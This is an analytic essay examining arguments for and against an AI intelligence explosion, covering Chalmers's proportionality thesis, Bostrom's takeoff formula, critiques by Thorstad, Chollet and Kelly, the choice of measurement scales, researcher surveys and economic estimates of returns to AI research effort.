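Suppose people create a system δ times as intelligent as themselves, where δ is greater than 1. By the second condition, the best machine this system can create is at least δ times as intelligent as the best that people can create, and therefore at least δ times as intelligent as the system itself. The same reasoning applies to every later machine, so after n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If δ is 1.1 and superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough.

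Chalmers notes that it is enough for the thesis to hold for one type of system, for one value of δ and for as many generations as superintelligence requires. The argument needs even less than this, as the table shows.

| Gain in each generation | Generations to a hundredfold increase | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 49 | none |
| 10%, then half the previous gain each time | never | 1.21 times the starting level |
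| 50%, then 95% of the previous gain each time | 16 | about 7,700 times the starting level |

The middle row is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent increase leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, and the process ends 21 percent above where it began. Returns also diminish in every generation in the last row, so the thesis is false there too, but the sequence passes 100 times its starting level sooner than it does with steady gains of 10 percent. Knowing that returns diminish is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, which depends on how large the first gains are and how quickly they shrink.

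The thesis also contains no dates. Growth is faster than exponential only if the percentage gains increase or the generations get shorter. Chalmers relies on shorter generations, because he expects AI+ systems to run on hardware much faster than the brain.

### The Turing example and diminishing returns

Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis itself. He expects a 10 percent increase in intelligence-related capacities to bring breakthroughs that raise the next generation's capacities by much more than 10 percent. His example is the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Chalmers writes that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that it was the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance".

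Thorstad objects that Turing's work is a single point in the history of computing, and that it came very early, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Thorstad grants that the thesis may have held then, but a defender has to show that it keeps holding through a long series of improvements, and one observation can't show that.

His other objection is that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design skill alone, and he allows such substitutions elsewhere in the paper. But Turing's machines could not design anything, so they are not evidence that better designers produce better designers. It is also not obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, since his achievements are a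 reason to think it was large.

These objections rule out the example as support for the thesis, but they do not show that the thesis is false. The thesis concerns how the skill of AI designers depends on the skill of whoever designed them, and in 2010 there was no evidence about that relationship.

Chalmers anticipated the problem of diminishing returns. His original paper calls them perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, meaning one that lies in the nature of intelligence and not in what people or machines choose to do. Besides the example of Turing, he argues that even if gains in intelligence shrink, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects. He also considers the worry that a series of small improvements could get stuck at a design that no further small change improves, and replies that designers can leap to a promising design some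 distance away.

Two years later the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this because they require each system to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but as Chalmers acknowledges, it leaves open whether such a series of systems will exist. On that question, he argues that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting the possible forms of intelligence. This is a good reason to think that intelligence above the human level is possible, but a much weaker reason to think that each step up makes the next one as easy.

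The fallback argument, which relies on speed alone, is stronger. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in several years. He thinks that even if this being were no cleverer than its human counterparts, it would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, if not mice.

He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. At least one commentator, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, came close. According to *Introduction*, the guest editor's preface to the symposium (Awret, 2012), Aleksander argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity.

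Chalmers also reports a parody he heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a form of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any training can do. Machines may escape that limit, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish that machine intelligence would run away.

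### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, tried to say more about what sets the size of each gain. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he writes

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort a given improvement requires. The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on how Bostrom expects the two quantities to behave.

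He expects optimization power to rise in two phases. At first people supply most of it, and they supply more as a project begins to look promising. Later the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the optimization power that produces the next one. If the system's optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, p is above 1 and growth is singular. If recalcitrance rises, growth is slower than exponential.

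His numerical illustration uses falling recalcitrance. Suppose a constant human effort, c, has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law combined with software progress. Constant effort can produce steady doublings only if each added unit of capacity gets easier, so that recalcitrance is 1/I. Once the system contributes as much effort as the people do, the equation is

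dI/dt = (c + I) × I

This is Moravec's V + V² in different units. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and I becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom puts a thousandfold increase at 17.9 months, though the equation gives 17.97. He offers the scenario only as an illustration and expects physical limits to intervene before I becomes infinite. But he does conclude that a takeoff lasting minutes to years is more likely than one lasting decades.

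Bostrom has several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level:

- If the first human-level AI is a simulated brain, programmers could quickly simplify it, or scan more talented people.
- A system that has just learned to read with understanding could absorb a library within weeks.
- Its owners could buy more computers and run more copies.
- Researchers might be missing a single insight, and once they found it AI could jump from below the human level to far above it.
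- A system's general reasoning might contribute nothing until it overtakes the system's specialized methods, after which performance would climb suddenly.

Thorstad accepts that the first three could happen, but he argues that they support a period of rapid improvement, not a sustained explosion. Any new technology has easy improvements at the start, and Bostrom concedes that simulated brains would run out of them. Humanity already has the contents of the world's libraries, and they have not made it superintelligent. A reader in the online discussion *superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* added that unused hardware and unread text provide one-off gains. The gain from reading applies only to a system that reaches the human level before it has absorbed the text. Today's language models absorb the text in training, before they reach that level, so they have already had most of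 this gain. Thorstad says that the missing insight and the sudden switch to general reasoning restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

He also thinks Bostrom misreads the history behind the 18-month doubling. Computing hardware improved at about that pace, but machine intelligence did not rise in proportion. The effort was not constant either, since the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

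The correction for effort weakens the argument less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over the same period. Effort grew only eighteenfold, so the effort per added transistor fell steeply. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, p would be about 1.8 instead of 2, which still gives singular growth.

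Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on how intelligence relates to hardware. Suppose intelligence rises by one fixed step each time hardware doubles, which is roughly the pattern Thorstad finds in measures such as chess ratings. Then each step has taken more effort than the one before, which means recalcitrance has been rising, and the formula gives slower-than-exponential growth. The same history would support an explosion if intelligence were measured on a different scale.

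### The comparison with faith

Some critics have asked whether people who believe in the singularity do so on faith. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, published in Eden and colleagues' 2012 collection, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, as momentous events that nobody can observe now. They concluded that belief in it is fideistic, meaning that it is held on faith without adequate support from rational argument or observation. In the same volume, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether the hope of living on as software is science or faith.

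The resemblance is real in places. Thorstad quotes Kurzweil's prediction that technology will "ultimately turn even death into a soluble problem". He also quotes a young Yudkowsky, who in 2001 called reaching the singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life".

The usual reply is that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Someone may accept Good's argument because they fear death, but that doesn't make the argument better or worse. This reply works against anyone who infers from believers' hopes that there will be no singularity. It doesn't answer Bringsjord and his co-authors, who complained instead that the belief lacks good support, an objection that can only be answered by providing such support.

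Bringsjord also argued against Chalmers that ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence, because no ordinary computer program can create a machine that computes things beyond the reach of every such program. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require computing such things. If human minds are within the range of ordinary computation, then that range includes minds from a mouse's to Einstein's, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein's was near the top of that range.

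*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) applies the worry about belief to surveys of experts. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. Only 31 percent of those invited replied, and according to *Making AI Inevitable*, about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized, so believers in the singularity may have been overrepresented. Bostrom then used survey results of this kind to argue that superintelligence deserved serious concern.

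### What AI researchers think of the argument

Later surveys drew on a much wider group and asked about the explosion argument directly. In the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, they presented a subset of these researchers with the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. They then asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

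The median answer was "even chance (41-60%)". An earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports 299 answers, and the same median in 2022 (386 answers) and 2016 (232 answers).

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that half of respondents in 2016 thought the argument was probably wrong: 12 percent called it quite likely to be correct, 17 percent likely, 21 percent about even, 24 percent unlikely and 26 percent quite unlikely. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they reveal a degree of disagreement that a median alone would not show.

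An even chance on this question does not imply an even chance of a singularity, because respondents had to suppose that AI already does nearly all research, and the argument concludes only that progress "could" become ten times faster. A single tenfold speed-up is also much less than the sustained acceleration that the singularity hypothesis requires. Respondents were more cautious when Grace and colleagues asked for forecasts. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an 80 percent chance after thirty years. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the figures were 10 and 60 percent.

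These opinions are three years old, which is a long time in this field. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote in AlexChalk's (2025) forum thread, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon".

More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The group included seven current and four former researchers at leading AI companies, and nine academics. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but in 16 of the interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

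The interviews cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and they found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. They also did not ask how likely the explosion argument was to be right. Their definition of an intelligence explosion was unclear about the rate of growth, which matters most here. They described each generation of AI as building the next "faster and better than the last time", which would make growth super-exponential, but called the result exponential.

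The study is more informative about why researchers disagree. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement, and that watching recent progress from the inside made them take it seriously. Some participants added that strong believers tend to move to the companies, which have investors to impress. Social pressure affects doubters as well as believers. One PhD student said that a person who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

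The academic taboo has weakened since then. In September 2026 the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others.

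## Is intelligence a quantity that could explode?

The explosion argument treats intelligence as a quantity that a machine can have more or less of, like mass. Thorstad grants this for the sake of argument, because he thinks the singularity hypothesis fails anyway. Other critics doubt that there is one general ability to increase, or that more of it would bring proportionally more power to act. Even if both doubts are mistaken, people may be able to rank systems by intelligence without having any basis for saying that one is twice as intelligent as another, and a growth rate requires numbers of that kind.

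### General in what sense?

François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence." He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialized in being an octopus, and a human's in being human.

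The theorem is true but has little bearing on AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it trivial, because it concerns problems drawn at random, most of which have no pattern to find. Yudkowsky made the same point with coin flips in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Consider three ways of predicting the next flip:

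- A fixed rule always gives heads a 73 percent chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads in a row, it gives heads a chance of 5/6. It learns any fixed bias within a few hundred flips, but if heads and tails strictly alternate it never gets much beyond even odds.
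- A person notices the alternation.

Each predictor works on a wider range of coins than the last, with very little downside. This is useful because the real universe has patterns. In a universe of pure noise, all the predictors would be equally useless.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gave a more careful version of his view, in which generality is a matter of degree and always relative to a range of tasks. He compared generality with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a set of tests would reveal a general fitness factor, yet the fittest person alive could not function on the surface of Venus. The mind has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

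This is a good reason to stop talking about universal intelligence, which a singularity doesn't require. Machines would need to far outperform people across the tasks that matter to people, including AI research. Chollet himself accepts that engineers may build systems with a broader scope than the human mind, or with more power to generalize within the same scope.

Chollet's definition of intelligence is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to measure an explosion. He defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. Skill alone doesn't count, because developers can produce as much of it as they like with unlimited training data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning captures the whole intuitive idea of intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of it. On Chollet's definition,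 an AI system could improve at every task on a long list without becoming more intelligent, if its developers had just used more data. If intelligence is defined as capability, the same improvement would count as a steep rise in intelligence.

Ord adds that people who agree on what kind of thing to measure must still decide how much each ability counts. If a new system is better than its predecessor at mathematics but worse at judging people, whether it is more intelligent depends on how much weight each ability is given.

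### From intelligence to power

In his 2017 essay, Chollet also argued from human experience that if the brain were the main limit on what a person can do, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. They don't, so he concluded that circumstances and culture set the limit.

Aaronson answered by pointing to von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky argues, more convincingly, that differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do, because human brains are all much alike. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. Studying the cleverest chimpanzees would not have shown that a related species could reach the Moon. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned.

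The Go example supports his argument less than he wants, because the program could play as many games as it needed in an exact simulation of Go. The chimpanzee example also has a weakness, because humans reached the Moon by accumulating knowledge over thousands of years, which fits Chollet's claim that much of human intelligence lies in culture and tools. But an AI system would start with access to that culture, so the limits on a gifted human raised without it wouldn't apply to the system.

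The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised a different objection in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), named after his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on Kurzweil's 97th birthday in 2045 and said "not much" would happen the next day. He argued that nobody can work out how cells age from the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and experiments on living things take months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than nature, but someone still has to check them against it.

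Kelly is right that AI would not produce instant cures, and he concedes that a superhuman AI would speed up science. His objection has less force against the self-improvement loop, because much of AI research consists of writing software and testing it on computers, which doesn't require waiting for cells to divide. These experiments still take time, but running them faster or designing them better can shorten the wait.

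Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could do no new physics or biology experiments, progress might be only 50 times faster. If they thought at normal speed but had computers a thousand times as fast, he expected progress to be at most five times faster. His guesses show that a believer in the explosion can accept that power rises less than in proportion to thinking speed, though a fiftyfold acceleration would still be enormous.

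### Thinking faster and thinking better

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that thinking faster, as Yudkowsky's researchers do, is different from being smarter, as Kelly's physicists are. He imagined a simulated society running on ever faster computers. If the people and their surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world appears to slow down. If the speed rises hyperbolically, their endless future fits into a finite time outside. Outsiders see activity that soon becomes too fast to follow. The society undergoes a speed explosion, but its inhabitants do not become more intelligent.

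The result changes if only the thinkers speed up. They can think longer about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but they receive less new information per hour of thought. Hutter suspects that thinking can extract only so much from limited information, which is close to Kelly's complaint.

How much speed improves decisions also depends on the task. In tic-tac-toe, perfect play is easy, so a faster player gains nothing. Chess has a perfect strategy, but computing it is far from feasible, so a faster program can keep finding better moves. Chalmers's fallback argument, which relied on speed alone, therefore works best for tasks like chess, which are limited by thinking rather than data.

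### Three scales for the same chess program

In the 2017 exchange, Chollet wrote that civilization's progress at solving problems had been "measurably linear". Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world GDP refutes this. They were partly measuring different things, but even one well-defined skill can appear to grow in several ways.

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the model behind the ratings gives

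odds = 10^(D/400)

where the odds are the ratio of the two players' expected scores and a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. The rating is therefore the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, which is proportional to the odds.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 points a year. The table compares a program that improves at exactly that pace with its original version.

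| Year | Elo gain | Strength relative to the original | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 376 | 8.7 | 89.7% |
| 20 | 752 | 76 | 98.7% |
| 40 | 1,504 | about 5,750 | 99.98% |
| 60 | 2,256 | about 437,000 | 99.9998% |

All three columns describe the same games. Progress is linear when measured in Elo points but exponential when measured as strength, which grows 24 percent a year and doubles in just over three years. The expected score has almost stopped rising after 20 years. Ord uses chess to warn that the statement "chess AI is only improving linearly" depends entirely on the choice of scale.

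The odds of winning are a natural unit for measuring chess skill because chess is a contest with an agreed way to decide who wins. General intelligence has no such contest, so the choice of scale is even less constrained.

### What survives of Thorstad's argument

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing resources behind it. He writes that exponential growth in computing has produced linear gains at best on almost any measure of performance. Exponential growth in intelligence would then require computing power to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

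His main evidence comes from Thompson and colleagues, who studied five fields. A tenfold increase in computing power went with these gains:

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Limit of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | none, but logarithmic |
| Go | 246 Elo points | none, but logarithmic |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points | 100 points |
| Drilling for oil (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells, after removing the time trend | 100 percent |
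| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | zero error |

None of these scales could have shown lasting exponential improvement in the underlying skill. A score capped at 100 has to level off, and an error cannot fall below zero. An Elo rating shows exponential growth in strength as a straight line.

Thorstad's claim that exponential gains need faster-than-exponential inputs is false for chess when strength is measured by the odds of winning. A tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 rating points, which multiplies the odds by about four, so strength rises roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produces exponential growth in strength, at a lower rate. The computing power that chess programs used grew by 38 percent a year, which on its own would raise their strength by about 22 percent a year.

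Thorstad invites his opponents to supply better measures that rise exponentially, and for games the odds of winning are one such measure. But the returns are still less than proportional, since ten times the computing power gives only four times the strength by that measure. One could invent a scale on which the returns are proportional, but the only reason to choose it would be to get that answer.

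Weather forecasting supports him more strongly. The error in three-day forecasts was 5.8 degrees in 1972. If each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by a third of a degree, halving it takes roughly 500 million times as much computing power. Yet if accuracy is measured as the inverse of error, halving the error only doubles the accuracy. Part of the difficulty comes from the atmosphere, where small differences in starting conditions grow into large ones, rather than from a lack of skill. Still, such problems also limit what a more intelligent system could do.

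Thorstad also questions what it means to say that intelligence has multiplied. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who accepts this has to say in what sense it is true, and why a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person in that same sense would have the enormous powers that proponents of the singularity expect.

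Chess shows how hard it is to measure a lead in ability. In July 2021, the best program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had ever held. If the two sets of ratings are comparable, the program was 46 times as strong as the best human player. By that measure it fell short of the hundredfold lead that some writers take as the minimum for a singularity, even though no human had a realistic chance of beating it in a match. "Orders of magnitude more intelligent" could therefore describe anything from a modest lead to total dominance, depending on the scale. Chalmers's comparison with humans and mice avoids numbers, but it still compares two distances, and which is longer can also depend on the scale.

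### Infinities that belong to the measure

A poor choice of scale can even create a singularity. Hutter imagined that perfect chess play has intelligence I = 1 and that programs improve steadily until they reach it. If someone instead measures intelligence as 1/(1 − I), the number goes to infinity when the programs become perfect. The programs and their games are the same on both scales, so Hutter saw no real explosion in the second.

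The mean time between failures, a measure engineers use, behaves in this way. It is how long a system runs, on average, before it fails. Counted in tasks, it is 1/(1 − R), where R is the system's reliability, the share of tasks it gets right. Suppose R starts at 90 percent and rises by one percentage point a month. The system fails once in 10 tasks at the start, once in 20 after five months and once in 100 after nine. After ten months it never fails, and the mean time between failures is infinite. That measure follows an exactly hyperbolic curve, with a growth exponent p of 2, although reliability has only risen in a straight line to 100 percent.

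Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. The equations Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 to describe a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that it was a coordinate singularity, which came from how they had labelled points in space and time and disappeared under a better choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre is an essential one, which no change of coordinates removes. An infinite mean time between failures is a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when engineers measure reliability instead.

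The same caution applies to an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. The time horizon resembles a mean time between failures, because a system that never makes mistakes could complete tasks of any length. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work tested. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with less computing power.

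Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance may level off on tasks without such a check. If so, a measure of computing efficiency could reach infinity while AI systems remained worse than people at some intellectual work.

### What a change of scale cannot remove

The choice of scale matters a lot, but some differences between growth curves remain when the scale changes. The table shows how three kinds of growth in a quantity, A, look when A is measured in other ways. The last column uses the formula that converts chess strength into an expected score.

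| Growth of A | Growth of log A | Growth of A/(1 + A) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | linear | approaches 1 but never reaches it |
| Doubly exponential | exponential | approaches 1 but never reaches it |
| Hyperbolic | goes to infinity on the same date | reaches 1 on that date |

Taking a logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth and super-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. It cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Suppose A follows a hyperbola that starts at 1 and reaches infinity at the end of year 10. Its base-10 logarithm is only 1 after nine years, but it reaches 6 about five minutes before the end of year 10 and passes every finite level in the time that remains.

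Ord calls two measures "similar" if unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other. Elo ratings and strength are similar, so the choice between them wouldn't affect whether chess ability counted as heading for a singularity, though it could affect whether progress counted as speeding up. An expected score is not similar to either, since it can never exceed 100 percent.

The claim of rapid growth needs only a named measure and a period. "Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year" is true or false regardless of what intelligence is, and so is a statement about the time horizon. Nobody has to settle whether the scale is the natural one, as long as they use the same scale throughout the argument.

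The singularity hypothesis needs a measure that tracks general ability, because runaway growth in a narrow skill could perfect that skill and change little else. The measure must also track the power to improve AI, or a rise in it would not speed up the next round of improvement. Ord doubts that time horizons do this, because they measure how long a task a system can handle, not how fast it works.

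Some economic models avoid the problem by measuring how much research labour AI supplies, which has natural units. Ord notes that these models describe an explosion in efficiency or labour rather than intelligence. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But a larger workforce is not the same as a more intelligent one, and Hutter saw no clear link between the number of people making a decision and how intelligent it is.

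## Would diminishing returns, bottlenecks or physical limits stop it?

The most common objection to an intelligence explosion is that each advance takes more work than the last, so even a fast-growing workforce would eventually fall behind. Counting research labour ignores how clever the researchers are, but it makes this objection testable.

### Ideas get harder to find

The main evidence comes from economics. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied industries, products and firms, and everywhere found that research effort was rising while research productivity, the progress made per researcher, was falling. Their best-known example is Moore's law, where an eighteenfold rise in research effort only kept the number of transistors on a chip doubling at the same pace.

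Thorstad adds examples from medicine and farming. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish in the shallows are caught first and the rest are harder for anyone to catch. He grants that artificial researchers could handle large amounts of knowledge better than people, but they too would find the remaining discoveries harder to make.

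Some economists doubt that these cases establish a general law. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that research on each product can get harder while entrepreneurs keep switching to new products with more room for improvement. Research productivity could then fall for every product that economists track but stay steady overall.

A stronger reply accepts the data. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times and research effort just over four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. For self-improving AI, the question is whether the research workforce would grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Human research needs bigger budgets and more graduates to keep up, whereas in an automated loop progress itself supplies the extra researchers.

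### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues state this race between labour and difficulty with the research model that gave the growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. As before, λ reflects the gain from extra labour and β reflects the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency, A, doubles the number of researchers if A measures how efficiently models run. If A measures how efficiently developers can train models, doubling it makes the researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that this has the same effect as doubling the workforce, which they call "potentially questionable". Either way, E is proportional to A, and the outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β.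 Progress speeds up when r is above 1, continues at the same pace when r is exactly 1, and slows down when r is below 1.

Researchers can estimate r from history. If A has grown at a steady rate, rising effort must have just offset rising difficulty, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. r is therefore the number of doublings in output for each doubling in input. For Moore's law, r is about five. That figure does not carry over to AI software, partly because the effort that Bloom and colleagues counted included spending on equipment as well as labour, whereas a software-driven explosion would have to run on roughly the chips available at its start.

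In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and output by the efficiency of algorithms. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below it.

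Ho and Whitfill call their data flawed because counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. They therefore tried a different measure of effort, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget after ChatGPT's release. With their central figures, r is about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. But this measure leaves out academic research, which AI companies also draw on. Since academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, including them would raise the estimate.

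Other errors could push estimates of r up or down. Computing power grew enormously over the period studied, and some ideas bring large gains only when developers train with a lot of it. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Estimates that credit such gains to research alone are too high for a world in which computing power stays fixed. Averaging the three fields does not remove this error, because all of them drew on the same boom in chips. Estimates could also be too low, because most count only improvements to a model's main training run and miss later training and better tools. They also treat a brilliant researcher as equivalent to some number of mediocre ones.

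### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double training efficiency.

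The pace becomes ten times faster after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

The next table shows the same calculation with lower values of λ, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling time at 4.5 months. In every row, A doubles nine times, a 512-fold increase.

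| λ | r | Ninth doubling takes | All nine take | Pace afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 16 days | 17 months | 11 times as fast |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 3.4 years | the same |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 8 months | 4.7 years | half as fast |
| 0.47 | 0.46 | 7.6 years | 23.5 years | one thirtieth as fast |

Progress continues in all of these cases. With r at 0.89, software still becomes 512 times better in under five years, but with r at 0.46, the feedback loop fades within a few doublings.

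The 17-month figure is less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because it depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. Halving both parameters leaves r unchanged but delays the tenfold pace to 32 months. In the original example, the equation also reaches infinity after about 19 months, so it must fail no more than about two months after the tenfold pace, if not before.

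A temporary burst can still happen if r is below 1. Suppose that full automation immediately makes research ten times faster, because artificial researchers vastly outnumber human ones, and that r is 0.46 from then on. The first six doublings would take about eight months, compared with 27 months at today's pace. Progress would then be roughly back to its old speed, so the acceleration would not be self-sustaining.

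### The slowest part of the process

So far the model has included labour as the only input to research. Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and borrows an illustration from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 days of work that AI can speed up and 10 days of work that it can't. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so it goes just over five times as fast. If AI does its part a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can't go more than ten times as fast. In general, if AI can speed up a share s of the original project time, the project can go at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

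The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that s stays fixed. If developers can speed up half of the remaining work, the maximum gain doubles from ten to twenty. They can also reorganize a project to rely less on its slow steps. Even a tenfold gain is large, and Chan and colleagues use that pace to illustrate a radical acceleration. The bottleneck argument is therefore much stronger against endless acceleration than against a large speed-up.

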